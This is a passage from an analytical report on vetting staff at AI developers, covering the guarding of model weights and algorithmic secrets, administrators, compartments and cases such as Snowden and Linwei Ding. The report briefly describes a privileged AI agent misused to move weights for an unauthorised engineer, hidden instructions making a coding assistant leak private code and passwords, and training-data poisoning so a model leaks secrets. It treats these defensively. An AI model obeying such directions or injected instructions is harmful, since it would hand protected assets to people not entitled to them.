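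Bandwidth caps also don't prevent sabotage, because someone can corrupt the weights without moving them out of the developer's systems. They don't protect algorithmic secrets either, since these may fit in a short message. Two-person review helps against sabotage if the reviewer is honest and understands the change, but reviewers can miss a subtle fault in thousands of lines of code, particularly when a trusted colleague wrote them.

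### Vetting after the controls

Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 1 percent chance of working for a foreign intelligence service, independently of the others. This figure is invented because nobody has published a reliable one. Among 100 people, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is a spy and a 26 percent chance that at least two are. The chance of at least two matters more under a two-person rule.

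If vetting catches half the spies, the chance of at least two among the 100 people with access falls from 26 to 9 percent. If the company instead cuts the group to 20 people and vets nobody, the chance falls to under 2 percent. Doing both brings it below half a percent. These figures assume that one employee being a spy doesn't make a second more likely, which understates the risk, because a foreign service that has recruited one employee can use that person to find another.

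The company should first reduce the number of people with access to the weights, which is also cheaper than vetting everyone. But attackers can then concentrate on the people who remain. RAND's experts estimated that, against an ordinary technology company with basic defences, the strongest states would have a better than 80 percent chance of making useful progress towards the weights with each of three methods: bribing or persuading an employee, extortion, and getting a trained agent hired.

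Vetting works unevenly against these methods. It works best against an agent who applies for a job, because an investigator can check for a false history or hidden foreign ties before the person gets access. Bribery and extortion usually begin after hiring, so only repeated checks have much chance of revealing them. Even repeated checks may fail, since a recruiter can pretend to represent a cause the employee believes in, such as openness about AI or slower AI progress. RAND cites a Defense Department study which found that colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking material. Attentive colleagues may therefore be as valuable as a background investigation, and a company can train them itself.

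The technical controls prevent ordinary theft by one person better than vetting does, and they should come first. But they are a poor substitute for vetting the people who can get around them. Government vetting is justified for anyone who can make full copies of the weights, or run unrestricted code beside them with no enforced cap on output. It is also justified for approvers if one of them and a single accomplice could release a copy. These people can do the most damage, and the most worrying attacker is a foreign state, whose agents a private employer is badly placed to recognise.

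Researchers who work through a narrow interface or under a strict quota don't need government vetting merely because they use the weights. The company's own background check and periodic screening should be enough, unless the researchers also know important secrets. Employees who only query a model need even less screening to guard against theft.

This division depends on controls that work in practice. If a company's interpretability team still uses software that exposes the full weights, and the cluster has no cap on outgoing data, every member of that team needs government vetting. With safer tools, most of them would no longer need it.

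## Do administrators and security staff need the deepest vetting?

The main reason to vet administrators and security staff more deeply than researchers is that they manage the permissions, keys, logs and alarms that restrict everyone else, and in a carelessly designed system nothing restricts them. For example, a cap on outgoing data stops a researcher from stealing the weights because the researcher can't change it. The people who can change it are usually administrators or security staff.

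### Seven jobs that can undo a control

People with this kind of power work in several parts of a company:

| Job | What the holder might do | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | Give themselves permission to copy the weights | A second approver, and a log kept by another team |
| Cluster operations | Read the weights from a machine's memory | Tools that repair machines without a direct login |
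| Key management | Decrypt stored weights | No access to the encrypted files |
| Build and release | Approve a harmful program for protected machines | Independent review of the code |
| Detection and response | Silence an alarm or delete its record | A copy of the logs that the team can't edit |
| Insider investigations | Warn a suspect or close a case early | Outside review of closed cases |
| Physical security | Let an accomplice into the machine room | Encrypted drives, and a second guard |

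Suppose an identity administrator adds their own account to the group that may copy the weights, makes a copy at night and then removes the account. Anyone who checks the group the next morning will see only authorized accounts. The log of changes would reveal the theft, unless the same administrator can edit it.

Build and release engineers turn source code into the programs that the company's machines run. Allowlisting, which lets machines run only approved programs, often relies on digital signatures to identify them. Whoever controls the signing key may be able to make protected machines accept a program that copies the weights. In 2020, Russian intelligence hackers slipped malicious code into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and the company unknowingly signed the code and sent it to about 18,000 customers.

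Guards and investigators may have no privileged network access. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, criticises methods that "narrowly focus on privileged user accounts" in its *Position Risk Designation Tool* (2025). It recommends looking at all of a job's access and responsibilities, many of which aren't obvious to people outside the role. The Australian government defines a *Position of trust* as a job that needs more than normal employment screening. Its examples include security chiefs, system administrators and privileged users, among other possible roles.

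An identity or cluster administrator may be able to steal a model without help, whereas an analyst who silences an alarm still needs someone else to take the weights. But that analyst would be extremely useful to a foreign service that has already recruited a researcher.

### What Edward Snowden's job allowed

Edward Snowden is the best-known example of an administrator who misused his access. In 2013, he gave journalists a huge collection of secret NSA documents. He had worked at an NSA site in Hawaii as a contract systems administrator for Dell and then, for a few months, as an analyst for Booz Allen Hamilton. He held a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence.

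Snowden's job gave him broad access and made copying files look like ordinary work. Lonny Anderson, the NSA's chief technology officer, told NPR in September 2013 that Snowden's duties had included moving sensitive documents on the agency's internal network to more secure places. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had also used his administrator's access to search colleagues' personal network drives, and had obtained some of their credentials by misleading them. Snowden denies stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers.

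An ordinary analyst with the same clearance would have found it much harder to collect as many files. The need-to-know rule is supposed to limit what a cleared person sees, but administrators often bypass it as part of the job because they can't move or repair files they can't open.

Snowden's clearance did not stop him from leaking, even though a contractor had reinvestigated him in 2011. According to the Wall Street Journal, a later government review found that the investigators had not properly looked into an apparent trip to India that he had failed to report, and had learned little from anyone except his mother and girlfriend. A more careful investigation might have raised doubts. But Snowden said he acted out of conviction, and background investigations are better at finding debts, lies and foreign ties than a political belief that may develop later. An AI developer could face the same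 problem with an administrator who comes to believe that the public should have the model's weights.

The NSA responded mainly by changing what administrators could do. Its director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for them in June 2013. In August he said the agency would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90 percent and automate much of their work.

In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general examined seven of the NSA's changes to privileged access and found that the agency had at least partly carried out four, including two-person control over data centres and machine rooms. But it had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or of people authorised to transfer data, and had not fully installed the technology for overseeing privileged users. That year the FBI also arrested Harold Martin, another cleared contractor, who had been taking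 secret material home for about two decades.

These cases support controlling administrators as well as vetting them. They show that a company would be unwise to give a vetted administrator unlimited access and then stop monitoring how it is used. They don't show that vetting is useless, because nobody can count the people it kept out.

### How US defence rules grade IT jobs

The US military has graded computer jobs by level of privilege since at least 1987. According to STIG Viewer's copy of a 2020 security requirement, people have privileged access if they can change other users' access to data, reconfigure network equipment, or reach the operating system in a way that could bypass controls. The definition also includes people who run security monitoring or have access to systems for criminal investigations and compliance, so it covers most of the security team.

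| Grade | Typical holder | Sensitivity | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-I | Privileged user, or officer responsible for a system's security | Critical-sensitive | Tier 5 |
| IT-II | Privileged user directly supervised by a vetted IT-I holder, or ordinary authorised user | Noncritical-sensitive | Tier 3 |
| IT-III | Other computer staff | Non-sensitive | Lower tier; the military does not use this grade for its current cybersecurity jobs |

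Privileged access normally puts a job in the top grade even if the holder needs only a Secret clearance or none. This is the closest official precedent for vetting administrators at an AI developer.

The Defense Department left these grades out when it replaced its 1987 regulation with a new manual in April 2017. The responsible office acknowledged the omission and told organisations to use OPM's Position Designation Tool in the meantime, though they could keep using the old grades. STIG Viewer's *Industrial Security* (2024) still instructs inspectors to look for an IT position level in classified contracts. The June 2026 edition of the same checklist cites the 2017 manual, so the grades seem to be used in practice even though the manual omits them.

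In a personnel security manual amended in January, the Department of the Air Force (2026) bars temporary employees from critical-sensitive jobs unless a senior official grants a waiver. A developer could sensibly apply a similar rule to interns and short-term staff who want administrator rights.

Two smaller practices would also transfer easily. STIG Viewer's *Security and Cybersecurity Staff Appointment, Training/Certification and Suitability* (2026) requires every system administrator and security officer to have an appointment letter stating the duties and requirements of the post. Such letters would give a company a reliable list of who holds these powers. STIG Viewer's *Validation Procedures for Security Clearance Issuance (Classified Systems and/or Physical Access Granted)* (2025) advises inspectors to check the clearance records of all privileged users and security overseers where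 possible, but only a random sample of ordinary users' records.

The June 2026 rules also require the manager responsible for a system's security to be a US citizen. A developer with an international staff would find this requirement harder to adopt. Citizenship is also a weak safeguard by itself, since Snowden and Martin were both US citizens.

A developer shouldn't copy the grades without adjusting them. An office printer administrator has privileged access, but a Top Secret investigation of that person would be a waste unless the printers offer a route to something important. The deepest check makes sense for people with power over the weights, the algorithmic secrets or the controls that protect them. However, the military also vets people who aren't administrators. The security vendor InfusionPoints (2026) reports that new defence rules make tier 3 the baseline for cloud providers' staff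 with system access.

### The counterintelligence hiring of 2026

AI developers have been recruiting people to look for insider threats. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine the year before. Revelio Labs, the workforce data firm that supplied these numbers, found that most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience.

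The companies have reason to hurry. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for planting a listening device in a company conference room, and the Justice Department alleged he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Anthropic warned in a filing before its stock-market listing that it expected people to keep applying for jobs under false identities.

Many recruits come from government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had filled "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff, from the US intelligence community. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.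 Constantin does not mention which roles the vetting covers.

OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Engineer Insider Threat Detection and Response* describes an engineer who would write and tune rules for detecting misuse of access and theft of intellectual property. OpenAI also wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience, who would combine logs, access records and interviews. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, puts the base salary at $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience at $140,000 to $275,000.

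OpenAI's advertisement for the senior job asks for an active US security clearance "or willingness and eligibility to obtain one", according to the copy on TryApplyNow, *Senior Global Security Investigator*. That rules out most foreign citizens, but an American who has never held a clearance can apply. Huxiu's account is stricter and presents a clearance as a requirement.

A clearance is a sign of trustworthiness, and it also allows officials to share classified intelligence with an investigator who has a need to know, so that the investigator can act on it. Officials can't normally share classified intelligence about a foreign recruiter, for example, with someone who isn't cleared. This is a good reason to clear a few investigators even if a company relies on lighter checks elsewhere.

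A former intelligence officer may have passed a thorough investigation years ago, but the government doesn't keep monitoring everyone who leaves. Without a new sponsor, a recruit's old clearance is mostly evidence about their past, so a developer should not treat service in the CIA or FBI as a substitute for vetting.

### Who checks the investigators?

An investigator knows whom the company suspects, what evidence it has and which alarms it has set, and a foreign intelligence service would value that knowledge highly. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, repeatedly searched the bureau's case files for his name and address to find out whether anyone was investigating him. The FBI once assigned him to study possible Soviet penetration of the bureau.

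The Department of the Air Force's manual grades such jobs as critical-sensitive. The grade covers counterintelligence staff, officials who decide on clearances, and background investigators whose work could cause exceptionally grave damage. It also covers auditors of other critical-sensitive work if their "neglect, action, or inaction" could do that much damage, which includes failing to report what they find.

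Government vetting has a particular advantage for a company's investigators, who can't credibly clear themselves. An outside agency can check them and the security chief who supervises them. Agencies make mistakes, so the company should also limit what investigators can do unobserved. Investigators need to read logs but have no reason to edit them. The company can record every search they make of personnel and case files, and have lawyers or internal auditors outside the security team review those searches. Investigators should not be able to open, close or view cases about themselves.

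### AI agents with administrators' powers

A developer may give AI agents privileged credentials so that they can restart machines, deploy software or change permissions. Anyone who directs such an agent can use its access. A junior engineer who is not allowed to read the weights could ask an agent with the necessary permissions to move them. If the agent complied, the engineer would temporarily have an administrator's access.

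Since the 1980s, computer scientists have called a version of this problem the "confused deputy," in which a program with more authority than its user misuses that authority on the user's behalf. The usual remedy is to limit each request to what the person making it is allowed to do. For an AI agent, this means issuing a short-lived credential for one task and recording who asked for it, because a log showing only the agent's account would not identify the person responsible.

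If a company does this well, an employee doesn't need deeper vetting just because they use a capable agent. Otherwise, everyone who can instruct the agent belongs in the same vetted group as the company's human administrators. The people who write the agent's standing instructions or approve its requests for more access belong in that group too, since they can affect what it does for everyone else.

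### How small the group can get

A serious objection is that nobody may need the deepest vetting if no single employee has dangerous powers. The defence rules partly reflect this, since a privileged user drops from tier 5 to tier 3 when a vetted superior directly supervises them. For model weights, though, the supervision has to happen before the user acts.

Splitting powers also tends to require more people. Suppose a developer wants two administrators available at any hour, one to act and one to approve, with nobody on call more than one week in four. A single team would need eight people. Separate teams for identity, keys, logs and releases would need 32 in total.

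The larger group can still be safer. Suppose again that each person independently has an illustrative 1 percent chance of being a spy. The single team of eight then has about a 1 in 370 chance of containing at least two spies, enough to take the weights. If a theft instead requires two people from the identity team and two from the key team, the chance that both teams have at least two spies is about 1 in 140,000.

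These figures assume that spies don't recruit one another and that the teams really are separate. One forgotten account with power over both would restore the original risk. The company should seek government vetting for all 32, along with the senior investigators, until independent testers have tried and failed to break the separation. After that, most members of the four teams could reasonably move to a lighter check.

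Some people would still need the deepest vetting, because somebody has to be able to repair the identity system when it fails, and somebody can redraw the boundaries between teams. A company can divide an emergency credential into parts so that several holders must act together to use it. The organisation that manages the internet's domain names protects its master key this way, requiring at least three of seven holders at a site. But that procedure is slow and suited to rare events, and a company whose cluster is failing in the middle of the night will want something quicker.

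At a developer organised like this one, the group might shrink to about twenty people: those who hold emergency credentials, those who can change the separation, and the investigators and their chief. The NSA had trouble reducing the number of its own administrators, which suggests that shrinking the group this far would be difficult.

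## Which researchers hold secrets that would call for a clearance?

A researcher who can't copy the model weights may still remember how the company trained the model. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, estimates that a thief has to move about 2 terabytes to steal a leading model, while about 1 kilobyte a month, or roughly 170 words, is enough to leak a damaging share of its developer's newest secrets. The quota of 1 GB a month would delay a lone weight thief for at least ten years, but it would still let through a million notes of that length every month. Technical controls therefore protect secrets much less effectively than weights, and the case for vetting researchers depends on what they know.

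### What an algorithmic secret looks like

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's work on model weights to this kind of knowledge. They sort it by whether it improves a model's initial training, its later refinement or the way the finished model runs. Their examples are all public now, but a rival would once have gained a lot by stealing them:

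- **Dividing a computing budget.** In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. For the same amount of computing, a smaller model trained on more text did better, and the best ratio was about 20 tokens of text for each weight.
- **Learning from human preferences.** People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to score well with the second.
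- **Speculative decoding.** A small, fast model drafts the next few words, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than writing them one by one.

An insider could pass on some secrets in a sentence, but nobody could memorise a complete training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between a secret's value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which nearly all modern language models rely, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

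A few words can give away something valuable, as in the recent case of OpenAI's Astra model. Before the model's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved its performance. The technique is reportedly called recurrent depth, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026). A model with recurrent depth passes its intermediate work through the same layers several times before it produces a word. Academic researchers had already published the general idea, so a rival would benefit mainly from learning that OpenAI apparently found it worth using in a leading model. The rival would still have to work out the details.

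Using a stolen technique requires computers, data and engineers, though a thief without them could sell it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that keeps receiving a leading developer's secrets can therefore make up for having fewer or worse chips.

### Why secrets spread

A company can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid anyone to store them on a laptop, but it can't confine a technique this way because researchers have to discuss it, test it and write it into code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company, FrontierOrg, whose training team has found a recipe that saves a great deal of computing. Dr Chen, who chooses training data for another team, asks a colleague how the recipe depends on the data. The colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat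 channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop.

Nobody at FrontierOrg has done anything unusual, but the recipe is now in the team's code, an internal document, a chat log, a laptop and the memory of anyone who read the message. The company can delete it from all of these except people's memories.

### How spies get hold of secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. The experts judged which methods of theft would be feasible for five classes of attacker, from amateurs with $1,000 to leading states with $1 billion, and how well various defences would work.

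The study lists 44 methods, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights and six are new. One new method is to poison a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. The other five need only someone to talk, listen or look: questioning former employees, drawing out current ones in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and watching or listening from outside or inside the building.

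The experts consistently gave the highest priority to methods that target people. These include bribery, extortion and planted applicants, which also threaten weights, as well as seduction and elicitation. In elicitation, a spy steers a seemingly innocent conversation towards the secret. AI researchers are easy targets for this because they are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details the company wants to protect.

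This ranking is a small group's judgement and isn't based on a count of actual thefts. Most of the group worked in security, three of them on human intelligence attacks, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research. They may know more about how spies operate than about how a research team would cope with the defences. But it would be surprising if they were badly wrong about the danger, since a secret short enough to tell someone in conversation is an obvious target for spies trained to approach people and get them talking.

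Vetting researchers can help against planted applicants, bribery and extortion, as it can for staff with access to the weights. It does little against elicitation, because the researcher who is drawn into talking is loyal, and it can't erase what researchers remember when they leave.

### What each security level requires of researchers

The five insight security levels match the five classes of attacker. ISL1 adds little for staff beyond a confidentiality agreement that covers algorithmic secrets. The requirements then grow as follows:

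| Level | Who may know a secret | Checks and limits on staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams that need it, as their managers judge | Security training and a formal exit procedure |
| ISL3 | People on a written list for each compartment | Screening of new hires in sensitive roles, spot checks, and monitoring for unusual computer use |
| ISL4 | As at ISL3, but nobody can open the most sensitive material alone | Insider-risk surveillance, approval of foreign travel, reporting of relationships, and review of publications |
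| ISL5 | Cleared staff, each working in only one top compartment | No remote work, tighter travel limits, and possibly housing on site |

ISL2 relies on the need-to-know rule and includes no background check. Screening starts at ISL3, for people who join the security team or research that involves many secrets, and the company can use either a commercial or a government service. The benchmark mentions only new hires, but a developer should presumably screen its existing researchers too, since they know more than new hires do.

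The surveillance at ISL4 is intrusive. A security team combines records of building entry, travel to high-risk places and unusual meetings with the content of staff communications, and looks for departures from each person's normal pattern. Staff who know the most sensitive secrets must disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. The company may also give each team a slightly different version of a recipe so that a leaked copy identifies its source, which helps to find a spy but doesn't recover the secret.

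Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention government-standard vetting when discussing both ISL4 and ISL5, but their detailed benchmark calls for cleared staff only at ISL5. At that level, only people within a single national clearance system, such as "cleared U.S. persons", can access particular secrets, and the company doesn't routinely share those secrets with foreign nationals on its staff. This would exclude many of the field's researchers. The benchmark also accepts an "equivalent verification process". That alternative matters in the United States, where neither knowing a company's unpublished technique nor handling its weights gives a researcher grounds for a clearance.

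A company can protect its weights and its secrets at different levels. If it chose SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the secrets, it would vet its cluster administrators closely but wouldn't check any researcher just because of what they know.

### Compartments in practice

A compartment is a set of secrets that only named people can see. At ISL3, FrontierOrg gives each compartment a codeword. ALPINE covers the training recipe, and SUMMIT covers Dr Chen's data work. When she asks her question again, an ALPINE researcher writes a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data, leaving out the techniques. The company logs the transfer, and its monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. Dr Chen gets an answer without joining ALPINE, so one fewer person knows the recipe.

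The same request takes longer at each higher level. At ISL4, two ALPINE researchers must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may not see its technical content, and two people carry the reply to her side on a storage device.

OpenAI has used a simpler version, called "information tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*, which draws on a Financial Times report, employees can work only on projects for which they have specific permission. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, only people with access to the project could discuss it. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the same report, adds that OpenAI also tightened its vetting of staff. The company grants project access itself, without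 a government clearance.

### A research group of 600

To see how far compartments could reduce the number of researchers who need clearances, suppose a developer has a research group of 600, including managers, reviewers and infrastructure engineers. The complete recipe for its best model has four parts: the model's design, the choice of data, the training procedure, and the refinement after training. At first everyone can read all the shared code and documents, so all 600 either know the recipe or could learn it in an afternoon.

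The company then makes each part a compartment. Most researchers need only their own part, and a hundred who test finished models need none. But some people have to work across the boundaries:

| Group | People | No part | One part | Two or three parts | Complete recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who develop the recipe | 400 | 0 | 364 | 24 | 12 |
| Researchers who test finished models | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
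| Infrastructure engineers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Managers | 25 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| Reviewers | 15 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 600 | 140 | 388 | 44 | 28 |

The number of people who know the complete recipe falls from 600 to 28. Twelve are researchers who fit the parts together, because a change in the data may require a change in the training procedure. Eight are engineers who take turns on call and need to see every setting when a training run fails. The other eight are senior managers who decide what goes into the next model and reviewers who check all of it for errors and dangers. A company that looked only for famous researchers would miss more than half of the 28.

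The 44 people who know two or three parts also deserve attention, because someone who knows the design and the data could complete the recipe with one accomplice who knows the other two parts. If the company seeks government vetting for them too, the total rises to 72 people, or 12 percent of the group.

Whether the company can stop there depends on how valuable a single part is. The rule about how much text to use for each weight would have been a small piece of any recipe, yet it was valuable by itself. Suppose the training procedure is equally valuable. If the 388 people who know one part are evenly divided among the four parts, 97 of them know only the procedure, and the number who need vetting rises to 169. If all four parts are that valuable, all 460 people who know at least one need vetting.

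ISL5 requires a clearance for anyone with access to a secret under its strictest protection, so the last of these numbers would apply if the company protected all four parts at that level. Compartments would then limit what each spy could steal, but the company would still need to vet more than three quarters of the group. ISL5 also forbids people to work across top compartments, except closely related ones. Read strictly, this rule would exclude the people who assemble the recipe. The company could treat the complete recipe as a separate compartment with 28 members, but they would then be the most valuable targets at the company.

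As with the weights, a smaller group is safer even before anyone vets it. Dean assumes that about 0.5 percent of important staff at the leading US company are spies or act under coercion, a rate he bases loosely on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. If each person independently carries that risk, the chance that a group contains at least one such person is:

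| Group | People | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before compartments | 600 | 95% |
| People who know any part | 460 | 90% |
| People who know several parts or the training procedure | 169 | 57% |
| People who know several parts | 72 | 30% |
| People who know the complete recipe | 28 | 13% |

A two-person rule can stop a lone engineer from copying the weights, but it can't stop a single spy from leaking a training recipe, because anyone who has read the recipe can later describe it to others without the second person present.

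Real companies may find it hard to make such deep cuts. Dean counts as privileged anyone with authorised access to more than a tenth of the past month's most important secrets. By that measure, all 460 people in the example would be privileged if the four parts were equally important. He expected the leading US company to have about 2,000 privileged people through 2026, then 200 and later about 100 during 2027. His forecast relies on AI systems taking over much of the research, so a developer that still needs hundreds of human researchers can't assume its number will fall as far.

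### Gaps between compartments

New compartments don't affect what people already know. On the day the company in the example introduces them, all 600 people may still remember the current recipe, and the table covers only the next one. Their knowledge loses value over time. If algorithms keep improving at the rate of 2012 to 2023, a two-year-old recipe needs about eight times as much computing as a new one to reach the same result. But for the first year or so, the company should worry about many more people than those on the new access lists.

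AI coding assistants can also undo the company's separation of its code. If an assistant can search all of the company's code, it may suggest a line from ALPINE to a programmer in SUMMIT. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code and passwords from private projects. Unless the company limits the assistant to what its user may see, everyone who can use it should be counted among the people who know the complete recipe.

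### Is the protection worth the cost?

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed that compartments and checks on staff are essential to protecting secrets, and broadly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. Measures that would slow research or change a company's culture were highly controversial. Whether they stressed the need for strong security or its burdens, the experts generally accepted both, but they differed on whether the benefit would justify the burdens at a particular company.

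This disagreement is hard to settle because security measures slow research continuously, while their benefit is uncertain. If compartments, travel rules and clearances slowed a company's progress on algorithms by a tenth, it would lose about five weeks of progress every year, whether or not anyone tried to steal from it. That would be too much to lose to prevent a theft that would bring a rival forward by a month, but worthwhile for a fair chance of preventing one that would bring a hostile state forward by a year. Nobody has measured either the slowdown or the chance of prevention, so people who agree about the threat can reasonably reach different conclusions.

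Some secrets would not last long enough to justify clearing the researchers who hold them. Some techniques give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them, while a clearance investigation can take months. Others become visible once the product is on sale. When OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, for example, competitors could see that the approach worked.

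The case for government vetting is much stronger for researchers who know a technique that outsiders can't infer from the product, that rivals are unlikely to find soon, and that would improve many future models. People who know a complete and current recipe usually hold several such secrets, so they should be vetted first. Researchers who know one such technique should be next, even if they know nothing else about the recipe. For the rest, the screening and monitoring of ISL3 are more proportionate, and the company can arrange them itself.

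Seniority is a poor guide to which researchers hold such secrets. A junior member of a small team may discover an important technique, and would know it long before an investigator could finish a background check. A developer that wants vetted people to hold its most important secrets therefore has to vet the teams likely to discover them in advance.

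## Can vetting stop knowledge from leaving in someone's head?

Vetting can make a developer less likely to hire or keep a spy, but it does nothing about most of the ways algorithmic secrets leave a company. Researchers change jobs, talk to friends and publish papers, usually without meaning to harm their employer. Background investigators look for dishonesty, foreign ties and vulnerability to coercion, and most people who take knowledge elsewhere show none of these.

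### Six ways for a secret to leave

| How the secret leaves | Background check before hiring | Continuous vetting | Duty of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft for a foreign state | May expose a planted applicant or hidden ties | Best chance of noticing later recruitment | Allows prosecution, if the thief is still in the country |
| Theft for a rival or a start-up | Little effect | May reveal an undeclared foreign business | Main deterrent and remedy |
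| Lawful job change | None | None | Covers particular secrets but not general skill |
| Careless talk | Almost none | Almost none | Helps if the speaker knows what is secret |
| Publication | None | None | Lets the company review papers first |
| Independent rediscovery | None | None | None |

A duty of secrecy applies to more of these routes than vetting does, but people have to recognise what it covers. No one can control rediscovery, because the law lets people use ideas they find for themselves.

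### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Google hired him in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The Wire China reports prosecutors' larger totals of over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages. According to the March 2024 indictment, he pasted text into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

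The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They would have been most useful to someone building a training cluster. Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own AI company in China and acted as its chief executive. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

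In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used the files, transferred them or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, including the company he founded (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of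 Google Trade Secrets* (2026)).

A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because Ding started copying files three years later. Continuous vetting would have had a much better chance of catching him. The indictment described a stay of nearly five months in China from October 2022, which official travel records would show. Cleared staff must also report foreign business interests, so Ding would have had to declare his company or conceal it, and concealment is a reason to withdraw access.

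Google could have found some of this without the government. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" in search of investment. According to the indictment, Google learned in late December 2023 that Ding had appeared as a chief executive at a Beijing investor conference, and only then searched his past network activity and found the uploads. A security team that read Chinese business news might have caught him earlier.

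The split verdict also shows how vetting differs from prosecution. Chhabria had earlier ruled that economic espionage does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft (Courthouse News), but prosecutors still have to prove the thief's intent or knowledge. Ding's incompetence may have helped him. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), and the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to help a foreign state. A vetting adjudicator could have ended Ding's access because of his undeclared company in China, without settling whom he was working for, but a standard that low will also exclude people who have done nothing wrong.

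### Xuechen Li and the move from xAI to OpenAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he had stolen secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the complaint said Li sold about $7 million of company shares and suddenly quit three days later. It also said he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and admitted trying to conceal it. These are allegations in a civil suit, whereas a jury found that Ding had committed theft.

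xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin wrote that the company had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). She dismissed a revised complaint for good in June. Asking a new hire to talk about past work, she held, does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

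Even if the suit had survived, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. This is likely to be one of the hardest questions in such cases, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a post on the law firm Beck Reed Riden's blog. An outsider can rarely tell from a model's weights or answers which technique its developer used to train it.

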